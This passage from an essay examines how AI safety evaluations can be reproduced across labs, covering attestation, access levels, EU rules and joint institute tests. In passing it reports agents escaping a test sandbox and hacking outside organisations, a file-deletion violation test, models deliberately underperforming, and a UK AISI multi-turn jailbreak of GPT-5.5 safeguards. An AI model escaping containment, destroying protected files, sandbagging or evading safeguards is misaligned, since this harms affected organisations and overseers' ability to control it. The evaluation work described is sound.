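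Proving a random sample would take much less time. The developer would commit to all 15,000 responses, and the evaluator would then choose 150 of them for proof, which would take about a day and a half. If another model had produced 5 per cent of the responses, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. If it had produced 1 per cent, the chance would be about 78 per cent. These proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, while ordinary servers use rounded fractions, so the developer would have to run the evaluation on a version of the model built for proofs, or the two sides would have to agree on how to treat answers that differ only through rounding.

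For frontier models, attestation therefore looks much closer to practical use. With either method, a developer could still prove that it safety-tested a cautious model and then sell access to a different one. To rule this out, it would have to give customers the same kind of proof, tied to the same published hash or commitment.

### An open-weight reference run

A much simpler measure, which needs no help from the developer, is to require every lab to run the evaluation on an open-weight reference model as well as on the closed one. The package can specify the reference model, a hash of its weights, and a fixed version of the engine. Each lab should run the reference model on its own machine, because using a hosting company would bring back the uncertainty about how the model is served.

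Suppose two labs run the deletion test for five epochs each and get these violation rates:

| | Lab A | Lab B | Difference that chance allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 4% | 10% | About 3 points |
| Reference model | 20% | 21% | About 5 points |

The closed model's rates differ by more than chance would explain, while the reference model's rates agree, so the labs should probably ask the developer what changed before they search their own code. If Lab B's rate for the reference model had been 32 per cent, they should look for a fault in one of the harnesses first. Lab B could also run the reference model first, to avoid paying for thousands of closed-model calls with a broken sandbox.

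If the labs use a deterministic engine, the same type of GPU and published seeds, they can also compare the reference model's transcripts word for word. The first difference would often lead to the cause, such as a missing tool or a different file in the sandbox. Comparing rates is less sensitive and, in the example above, would miss a fault that shifted the reference score by 3 points.

The reference model has to be capable enough to reach the steps where it could break the rules. A weak agent might give up before it tried to delete anything, and two labs would then agree on a rate of zero even if one of them had made the protected files read-only. A model that breaks the rules in about a fifth of attempts would reveal that kind of difference. Some code also runs only for the closed model, such as the part that converts tool calls into the developer's format. If that code had a fault, the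 labs' reference scores would still match, so the fault would look like a change in the closed model.

Agreement between labs' scores on the reference model doesn't show whether the closed model is still the same, even when their closed-model scores match too. The developer could have changed the closed model before either lab's run, or in a way that this test doesn't measure. But nobody can retire a copy of the reference model that a lab has already downloaded, so a new lab could still use it in five years to check that it had rebuilt the harness correctly, even if the closed model is no longer available.

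## Restricted tasks, logs and model access

Even when a developer keeps a model unchanged, a second lab often can't get the test questions, the transcripts or the model version the developer tested. FAIR allows controlled access but calls for a public description of what exists and how to apply for it. Secrecy therefore conflicts with FAIR mainly when the description must also stay private.

### Why evaluators withhold parts of a test

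Published test items can end up in a later model's training data. If a model can solve 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks unaided, but has memorized the solutions to a random 30 per cent of them, it will score about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58 per cent. A second lab that tests the same model on the same tasks will also get about 58 per cent, so the score is reproducible even though contamination has inflated it. In the file-deletion test, a model that had seen the scenarios in training might recognize them and leave the protected folder alone, which would make it look safer than it is.

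The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions canary strings as one precaution. A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that evaluators put in test files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. It fails if someone copies the questions without the string, or if a developer doesn't look for it. Keeping the test items private is safer, and it fits FAIR easily because the evaluator can still publish a description of the test, the number of items, a hash of the dataset and the conditions for access.

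Tests that involve hazardous information are harder to describe openly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that detailed transcripts could reveal information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. A precise summary can also be dangerous. If a public record listed the steps of making a pathogen that a model could help with, an attacker would learn what to ask. The evaluator would have to publish a vague description of such a test and restrict the detailed one, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether the test was relevant to them.

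Running a test can be dangerous too. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. If a shared cyber evaluation had a weak sandbox, every lab that ran it would take the same risk. The owner of such a test has good reason to check another lab's security before sharing the package.

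Confidentiality before a model's release is a more temporary problem. An evaluator may be unable to publish even a description of the test, because an entry in a registry would reveal that the model exists. It could instead add a long random number to the full record and publish a hash of the two together. The random number would prevent anyone from working out the contents by hashing likely guesses. After the launch, the evaluator would publish the record and the number so that anyone could confirm that the record hadn't changed.

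Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can change a model substantially in the last few weeks before release, so the version evaluators tested may differ from the one customers get. Nobody can rerun the test on the earlier version unless the developer keeps it available.

### What each level of access makes reproducible

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for external evaluators, called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level combines access to the model with information about it. They don't say which results a second group could reproduce at each level, but the last column of this table follows from what the group would have:

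| Level | Access to the model | Information | What a second group could reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning traces, versions from during training, a version without safety training, classifiers on or off | System prompt, available tools, brief statements about the developer's own results | Scores from an outside evaluator's package, with and without safeguards |
| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning, classifier responses | Also sampling settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's methods | Scores that depend on sampling settings or on further training |
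| AL3 | Also activations (the model's internal signals), gradients, full access to classifiers | Also the design of the agent scaffold, full internal reports and transcripts | The developer's own agent tests, and findings about the model's internals |

The version without safety training, often called "helpful-only", matters a great deal for tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer reports that its helpful-only model answered 60 per cent of a set of questions about virus experiments. An outside lab gets 8 per cent on the same questions because the public model refuses most of them. The two results are consistent, since the public model's score reflects its refusals as well as its capability. The interface for the deletion test has an entry for the developer's safeguards, but switching off a classifier doesn't remove refusals that the model learned in training, so a package for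 dangerous capabilities needs a separate entry for the model's version.

Reasoning traces help a lab tell whether a model failed a task, refused it or deliberately did badly. They also help the lab check a published count of how often a model seemed aware that it was being evaluated.

Log-probabilities, which become available at AL2, can make some comparisons more precise. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question. If a lab asks the question 100 times, its estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With log-probabilities, the lab can read the 30 per cent from one request, apart from small rounding differences. This works when the model answers immediately with a single letter. Log-probabilities are much less useful for an agent that reasons at length and takes 30 steps, because the chance of a violation depends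 on a huge number of possible paths.

An evaluator can replay a developer's transcripts without access to the model, but this scheme provides transcripts only at AL3, the level that also includes the model's internals. The design of the developer's agent scaffold is at AL3 too. Charnock and colleagues put this information at the top level because a leak could help competitors and attackers, but they say that companies can mix levels. Reproducing a developer's agent test would often require only AL1 access to the model but AL3 information about the test.

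Deeper access to the model has its own risks. For example, researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and using confidentiality agreements. They consider AL2 clearly feasible.

Practice was well behind this when they wrote in January 2026. They knew of no external evaluator that had tried AL3's access to internals on a closed model. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. A few days leaves an evaluator little time to fix a broken harness, let alone repeat someone else's test. Access can also come late. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's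 Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). If one of those partners had published a worrying result on the first day, ENISA couldn't have checked it for three months.

### Sharing a test without publishing it

An evaluator can publish a full description of a test and a few sample items while keeping the rest private. Another lab can then replicate the test by writing its own items to the same description. Publishing half the items also lets evaluators check for contamination. If a model scores 60 per cent on 100 public items and 45 per cent on 100 private ones, the 15-point gap is slightly larger than the 14 points that chance would usually allow. The model may have seen the public items, or the private ones may be harder. Testing models that predate the public items could help settle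 this, since they should show the same gap only if the private items are harder.

Private test questions become less private with use, because an evaluator who tests a closed model sends every question to the developer's servers. Companies that sign the EU Code promise external evaluators that they won't store or analyze the inputs and outputs of test runs without permission, but an evaluator would have trouble verifying that they comply.

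A neutral host can keep the test items from the developer altogether. NIST launched such a service, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Every model gets the same data and scoring, which removes the kind of difference that produced two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B.

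AITE is still small, and it doesn't yet test dangerous capabilities. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three image-based tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on checking genetic variants and 3,000 on recognizing public-safety events. It lists only one model, an unnamed open-source example. NIST hopes to host hundreds of tests eventually. It presents the programme as a general measure of performance, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes it as focused on safety analysis.

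The same design could work for safety tests, with some changes. NIST's *FAQs* say that the agency protects submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret. The most hazardous biological tests might need stronger protection, and a frontier developer might refuse to give its weights to any host. A rerun by NIST of its own test would only be a repeat. To reproduce the result, a second host would need both the private data and the model, so the data provider and the developer would each have to trust another organisation.

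The evaluator can also send the test to the company that holds the model. The weights never leave the company, and the company can run the test on versions of the model that it would not share. However, it could change the test, leave out bad runs or keep the test items for training. Hardware attestation or an evaluator watching the run in person would reduce these risks. The company also has to run outside code near its most valuable files.

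The three arrangements require trust from different people:

| Arrangement | The test's owner has to trust | The developer has to trust | Readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public description, private items | The developer not to keep the items | The evaluator to run and score the test properly | The evaluator's account of the private items |
| Neutral host | The host not to leak the items | The host to protect the model | The host's harness |
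| Test sent to the developer | The developer to run the test unchanged and report every run | The evaluator's code to be safe | The developer, unless someone else supervised |

When a developer wants the public to believe a safety finding, sending the test to the developer is the weakest of these options unless someone supervises. It may still be the only way to test a model that the developer uses in-house and doesn't plan to release.

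### What a reader can check with STREAM

Most people will see only the developer's published report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed a standard for such reports, with advice from 23 experts, in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, although much of it would suit other subjects. Its checklist has six parts:

| Part | Examples of what the report should state |
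|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, plus a sample item and response |
| Test and scoring | Number of items, who or what graded them, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, techniques used to draw out the capability |
| Performance | Average or best score, number of runs, uncertainty |
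| Baseline | How people performed on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, what would disprove it, and any notable disagreements |

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a score on a modified version of ProtocolQA, a public test about laboratory procedures. The company had changed the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. Anyone who compared that score with one from the original test without noticing the change would have underestimated the model.

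A reader can check the reasoning and some of the arithmetic in a report that meets the standard. For example, if a report gives a score of 60 per cent from one run of 50 questions, with a margin of error of 3 points for similar questions in general, the reader can tell that the margin is far too small, because the usual formula gives about 14 points. The reader can also see whether the developer tested a helpful-only version of the model and whether the score crosses the report's threshold for danger.

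But the reader can't confirm that the model got that score, that the answer key was right or that the developer reported every run. McCaslin and colleagues say STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation itself. They also acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the model, scaffold or test may be private.

When a detail is too dangerous to publish, they recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. How much this helps depends on what the third party did. A statement that it received the grading rubric is much weaker than one that it regraded 50 answers and agreed with the original grade on 47.

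STREAM and a workflow package would work well together. Much of the STREAM checklist asks for prose that software can't verify, such as an explanation of the elicitation "in sufficient detail". A developer could publish the STREAM report as the package's open description and give the hashes, code and logs to authorised labs, which could then check that the package matched the report.

### What the EU Code requires

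Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed that evaluations under the EU's AI Act should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The Code of Practice includes all of these except portability. Under Appendix 3.1, companies that sign the safety chapter commit to evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes reproducibility. This means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. As noted earlier, a company can show reproducibility without anyone having rerun the test.

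The Code gives only examples of how to show reproducibility, and successful peer review is one of them. Another is to securely give the AI Office adequate amounts of the evaluation's data and code, with documentation of the methods, environments and elicitation techniques. This is close to a workflow package, delivered to a regulator instead of the public, but the Code doesn't define "adequate amounts" or require exact versions or hashes. The reproducibility requirement applies to the full risk assessment that a company carries out before placing a model on the market and after certain major changes, not to the lighter tests it runs during development.

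Other parts of the Code give the AI Office material for checking results. A company must explain in its report to the Office how each relevant evaluation was run and scored and how the model's capabilities were elicited, and it may remove only what national security law requires. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. If a fault affected 10 per cent of attempts, five samples would have only about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including an example of it.

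Companies have to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The Code has no matching rule for keeping the model available, so a regulator could have a detailed description of a test but no model to run it on. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

Enforcement doesn't appear to have tested the reproducibility requirement so far. The Code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information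 on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The legal argument in the first public dispute is over whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, not whether anyone can reproduce an evaluation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office sent the companies requests that covered external evaluation, among other subjects, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

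The AI Office may also lack the staff to do many reruns itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, as Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Office's safety unit.

### Is reproduction by a few groups enough?

A critic could argue that secrecy makes independent reproduction impossible. In most sciences, a sceptic can in principle get the materials and repeat the experiment. With a restricted safety test, the developer or a government decides who may try, and the people most likely to doubt the result may never be given access. Evaluators that hope for access to the next model also have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. McCaslin and colleagues give examples from other industries of what can happen when a company controls the evidence.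 Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

I would not dismiss this argument, but it proves less than it seems to.

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know whether the reported result is right. A single competent group with full access could find faults such as a read-only sandbox or an incorrect answer key. If three groups each had a 60 per cent chance of finding a given fault, and their chances were independent, at least one would find it 94 per cent of the time. If all three ran the same package, they would be more likely to miss the same faults, so at least one group should build its own test from the description.

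Suitable groups already exist. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced agreements for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Defense One reports. Government institutes have also tested some models jointly.

A reproduction by such a group is more convincing if the developer didn't choose the group and can't block its findings. The EU Code defines independent evaluators as free from the company's financial and managerial control and lets them control the publication of their findings, but only within existing confidentiality obligations. In its public statement, the group should therefore say what it received, how many times it ran the test, how far its score differed from the developer's, and what it wasn't allowed to check or publish.

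Once a restricted test has become too easy to be useful, it no longer needs protection from contamination, and its owner can publish the items unless they are hazardous. If the owner published a hash of the dataset at the start, anyone could then confirm that these were the original questions and look for mistakes that the authorised groups missed.

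## What happened when separate groups ran the same evaluation

Several groups have repeated another group's evaluation and published what went wrong. Most used public tests and open models, so secrecy and access weren't a problem. A workflow package should prevent most of the remaining faults, but it would reproduce a few.

### Rerunning HELM

Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen benchmarks on three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. Stanford's HELM project had already published official records for all of them. The team converted both sets of records to the Every Eval Ever format and compared them item by item, matching questions by hash.

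In three of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the rerun contained none of the official questions, so the results could not be compared. All three involved Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same product. HELM builds a table of possible pairs and draws 1,000 of them with a fixed random seed, so every lab should get the same ones. But a newer version of pandas, a common data library, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed picked different pairs. Because HELM numbers questions by their position, the question numbers still matched, and a lab that compared results by number would have compared answers to different questions.

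The largest disagreement in the other 39 combinations was for Pythia on a synthetic reasoning test. The official record contained only blank answers, all scored zero, while the rerun had real answers and a low score. Pythia had produced text in the official run too, but every answer began with a line break, and the recipe had each answer cut off at the first line break. The official run apparently went through the hosting company Together AI, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software on a local machine.

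On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed on about 92 per cent of items for each model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The recipe uses a temperature of 1, so answers vary between runs. If a run has probability *p* of getting an item right, two runs agree on it with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If *p*, the chance of a correct answer, were about 4 per cent for every item, two runs would agree 92 per cent of the time, almost always because both were wrong. The two sides also recorded different numbers of answers per question. The recipe specifies five, but the official records contain only one. If a model gets a question right on a tenth of its tries, a measure that accepts any correct answer gives it a 41 per cent chance of passing with five answers and 10 per cent with one.

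Some smaller differences, mostly for Pythia, remain unexplained. The number format, the tokenizer or the serving software could have caused them, but the records aren't detailed enough to tell.

| Fault | Would a package have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Different product pairs | Yes, with a container that included the original pandas version. A hash of the chosen questions would also have stopped the run. |
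| Blank answers | Probably. A required count of blank answers would have flagged the official run before anyone published it. |
| One answer instead of five | Yes, if the interface had required five. |
| Random variation on WikiFact | No, but repeated runs would have shown how much agreement to expect. |
| Unexplained differences | Perhaps, if the package had fixed the model files, number format and serving software. |

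The Entity-Matching fault is the best argument here for hashing data. The recipe listed its source files, sampling method and seed, which most researchers would have accepted as a full description.

### Three institutes, one model

Government institutes ran their first joint test in October and November 2024. Teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which has since been renamed and whose guidance is discussed in previous sections. They used two frameworks, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and compared scores on two public benchmarks. The US team also ran a third benchmark, a knowledge test in fourteen languages.

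| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that the differences came from how the software extracted final answers and from limits on response length. After the correction, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, so about six in ten of the errors first attributed to the model had come from the test setup.

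The UK and US scores still differ by 1.6 points. If the margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, that is about the largest difference that would usually occur by chance. The UK also used different worked examples.

The SQuAD gap was intentional. The US team optimised its prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other two teams gave basic instructions, to which Singapore added four examples and the UK added none. Debugging would not bring these scores together, because the teams had set up different tests of the same model.

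If all three teams had used a shared package containing Singapore's GSM8K harness, they would probably all have scored around 90 per cent and concluded that the result was sound. As in the LLaMA case, the teams found the fault because they had used separate harnesses, and explained it by sharing code. In a safety test, the second lab would therefore do well to build its own version from the description and open the first lab's package only after recording a score. The network discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

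### Agreeing on the setup in advance

For its second exercise, in February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on the prompts for its cybersecurity tests before anyone ran them. The UK then tested Mistral Large in Inspect on Cybench and on a French benchmark, with a temperature of 1, a limit of 100 messages and ten epochs. This produced 800 attempts on Cybench, in English and Korean, and 130,000 on the French test. Other members helped to analyse the results. According to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the common setup saved time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling interpretations and logs.

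When one institute runs a test and several others read the logs, their conclusions are less independent than if each had run the test itself. The institutes reading the logs can catch scoring mistakes, but a fault in the setup affects everyone's conclusions.

The larger part of the exercise tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on about 700 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, though only part of the set was available in some languages. Australia repeated the test in Mandarin and Japan repeated it in Japanese, using the same settings but slightly different serving environments. The network's summary has no side-by-side scores for these repeats. Singapore also ran the English test three times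 and judged the results consistent enough to use one run per language.

Scoring was a bigger problem. Japanese reviewers read one model's answers to 400 prompts and found 81 unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 answers, all of them among those 81. A lab that reran the test with the same judge might well have confirmed an unacceptable rate of about 10 per cent, when the reviewers' rate was 20 per cent. For the second model, the judge flagged 11 answers and the reviewers flagged 30.

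People in different places can also need different rules. The Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers noticed that one prompt meant to test copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, so helping with the request wouldn't be a violation there. A rubric included in a package would have to state which country's law applies.

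Translation also changed some tests. An English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy". The two prompts had the same number in the dataset and the same intended purpose, but the Malay request was much more innocent. Hashes would confirm that each lab had the correct Malay text but would not detect the poor translation.

### The agentic exercise

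The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran two agents once in each language, and institutes with speakers of each language reviewed the transcripts. On average, one agent behaved acceptably in 46 per cent of tasks and the other in 23 per cent. But UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement rates of about 23 and 28 per cent between the human reviewers and the two judges. Reviewers also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Unless labs agree on the answer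 to such a task before the run, they can score the same transcript differently.

The joint report gives the closed model's pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent in the Canadian section and 60 per cent in the French section. The first figure fits 89 passes out of 156 attempts. Excluding eight attempts that reviewers couldn't classify would raise the rate to 60 per cent, although the sections may have differed for some other reason.

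The other half, on cybersecurity, came closer to using a package. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench's 40 tasks and InterCode's 79. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and access to the Bash and Python tools. They then varied one setting at a time and split the analysis with three other institutes.

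Most of the changes mattered less than expected. In a statistical model of all the runs, rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Agents that lost their Python tool often ran Python from Bash instead. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the success rate. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68 per cent of InterCode and 11 per cent of Cybench.

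Temperature was an exception. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that other sampling settings explain this. Model F's output was sampled only from the 64 most likely next tokens, excluding the least likely of those, while Model E had neither restriction. Setting the temperature to 0.7 in the baseline therefore didn't make the two models' sampling equally random, so a package would need to record the other settings too.

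The report's summary of findings reverses this result and says that Model F was the sensitive one. UK AISI repeats the error on its website. Readers can spot the mistake only because the full analysis is also public.

The InterCode environment had faults that every lab using it would have shared. Task 79's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Task 7 required a download that the virtual machine couldn't reach, and both agents failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. The search probably produced some false alarms, and agents could sometimes work around the problems, so the environment didn't cause all of these failures.

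A package could guard against this by including a working solution to each task. Before testing a model, the harness would run the solution inside the sandbox and stop if the solution failed. This check would have caught the missing download in Task 7 but not the wrong filename in Task 79, since a prepared solution would open the right file regardless of the filename in the instructions.

Only the first exercise's summary shows the institutes' own scores side by side. The later exercises are better evidence of which settings and scoring rules matter than of how closely separate institutes' results can match. The network doesn't appear to have published a joint test in 2026. It has concentrated on written guidance, and AISI says members will next work on best practices for agents.

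### METR changes its framework

A single evaluator can also face this problem when it replaces its own software. METR moved its time-horizon tests from its Vivaria framework to Inspect and added new tasks at the same time. According to OpenAI, METR announced the change as Time Horizon 1.1 and re-evaluated models under the new setup so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the measurement for a change in the models.

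Rerunning was safer than converting the old scores. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths, so new tasks can move the estimate even if the model performs as before. A new framework can also change how tools respond or when an attempt runs out of time. An evaluator can separate the two effects by running the old tasks in both frameworks, then adding the new tasks in the new one.

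This only works while the older models are available. After that, an archived package would still preserve the old setup, so evaluators could run the old test on a new model to link the two series.

### When the best setup depends on the model

The main argument against a fixed package is that no single scaffold or budget suits every model. Labs that run the same package could all get the same score and all underestimate the model's capabilities.

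CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, provides a striking example. Batzner and colleagues list results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus with two scaffolds, the benchmark's own CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 points |

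With CORE-Agent, the older model appears to be better. With Claude Code, the newer one is far ahead.

The percentages are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's drop amounts to four tasks. If the tasks are treated as independent, chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 points between two such scores, so the drop may be due to chance. The newer model's gain is too large for chance alone to explain, as is the 44.5-point difference between the two models' changes, which has a standard error of about 14. The results are therefore strong evidence that the two models responded differently to Claude Code, but only weak evidence that it harmed Opus 4.1.

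A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best choice for its model. On the CocoaBench agent test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.5 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Code and 34.0 per cent with OpenClaw, a scaffold from outside Anthropic. The gap could be chance, but an evaluator who assumed Claude Code was the strongest option would not have tested the alternative.

Individual scaffold features can also affect results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's simulated networks when the scaffold uses compaction, which condenses a long history while keeping the important parts. If a package's scaffold lacked compaction, every lab using it would underestimate the model in the same way.

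Token budgets raise a similar problem. On UK AISI's simulated networks, performance was up to 59 per cent better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million. In the joint exercise, though, doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it mostly spent the extra tokens repeating itself. The tests used different models and tasks, so these results don't conflict. But a package that had fixed the limit at 2.5 million in 2025, because more tokens didn't help, could seriously underestimate a newer model's performance.

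One way to handle this is to set a high token limit and report the score at every lower one. Seah and colleagues did this with stored logs, counting an attempt as a success at a given limit only if the agent had succeeded within that many tokens. One set of runs with a 5-million-token limit can therefore give a rough estimate of the score at 100,000 or a million. The method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under the lower limit, which may be wrong if the scaffold tells the agent how many tokens it has left. It also can't estimate scores above the highest limit tested.

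### What the package should fix

OpenAI's playbook from May 2026 offers a way out of this dispute, because it recommends a different setup for comparing models, for drawing out the most a model can do and for testing safeguards. A package could follow the same division:

| Claim | What the package fixes | What each lab may change | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A does better than model B under shared conditions | Tasks, scoring, budget, and one scaffold or a small set chosen in advance | Nothing except random seeds | Model A's lead disappears in an adequately sized rerun |
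| A model can't do a dangerous task even with strong elicitation | Tasks, scoring, sandbox and a maximum budget | Scaffold, prompts and tools | Any lab gets the model to do it within the budget |
| Safeguards resist an attacker with given resources | Safeguards, forbidden requests, scoring and the attacker's resources | The attack | An attack within those resources succeeds |

A fixed package works well for comparing models. METR makes a reasonable compromise by using a small set of scaffolds and keeping the tasks, scoring and curve-fitting method the same within each batch of estimates. The choice of scaffold can still favour one developer. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible common scaffold for coding agents, and OpenAI's models may have had more training with it than competing models. An evaluator could test for this by running every model with each developer's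 scaffold and checking whether the ranking changes.

To measure the most a model can do, the package should fix the test but let labs improve the scaffold. The first lab would publish its exact scaffold so that a second lab could rerun it and check the original score. The second lab would then try to beat that score with its own scaffold. For example, a developer might report that its model solves 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, below a safety threshold of 50 per cent. If an outside lab gets 31 per cent with the developer's scaffold and 58 per cent with its own, it has reproduced the developer's score but shown that the model can exceed the threshold. If its own scaffold gets only 20 per cent, the developer's finding stands, since the outside lab may have built a worse scaffold.

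A lab that can choose its scaffold can also more easily pick a lucky result. If it tries five scaffolds on 45 tasks, and the model's true success rate with each is 50 per cent, the best of the five will typically score about 59 per cent. The network's advice to keep separate tasks for adjusting prompts should therefore apply to scaffolds too, and the package should record how many the lab tried.

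OpenAI recommends also reporting the expected cost of a success when evaluators can measure repeated attempts. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, a success costs $400 on average. A low success rate could still be dangerous if attackers can afford to keep trying. The package can calculate the expected cost from the logs if the harness also records the cost of failed attempts.

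Testers need the most freedom when they test safeguards, because real attackers adapt. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a custom scaffold that kept the attack going over many turns, even after the safeguards blocked a request. A package of past attacks can show whether a developer has fixed known weaknesses, but it gives little evidence about new ones, particularly if the developer has had time to train against the packaged attacks.

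### Tests of a model's tendencies

OpenAI's advice doesn't cover tests of a model's tendencies, such as the file-deletion test, and neither a fixed comparison nor strong elicitation suits them well. An evaluator who searched for the scaffold that produced the most deletions would learn that the agent can misbehave, but not how often users should expect it. Testing with one fixed scaffold gives a rate, but that rate may not apply with other scaffolds.

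The scaffold can even create the behavior. For example, an agent might delete a folder because compaction dropped the user's instruction to leave it alone. The same model might never do so with a scaffold that kept the full history. The deletion would then be a real risk only for people who use compaction.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives the network's view that evaluators should measure either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the purpose. Expected use seems the better choice for measuring tendencies. The package could include several scaffolds that people use and report a separate violation rate for each.

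If those rates were 4, 6 and 15 per cent, their simple average would be about 8 per cent. But if nine in ten users had the first scaffold and the rest were split evenly between the other two, the average across users would be under 5 per cent. Developers may know how their customers are split across scaffolds, but outside evaluators often won't, and the split can change within months. A second lab should therefore try to reproduce each rate separately and treat any overall figure as an estimate that depends on who is using the model.
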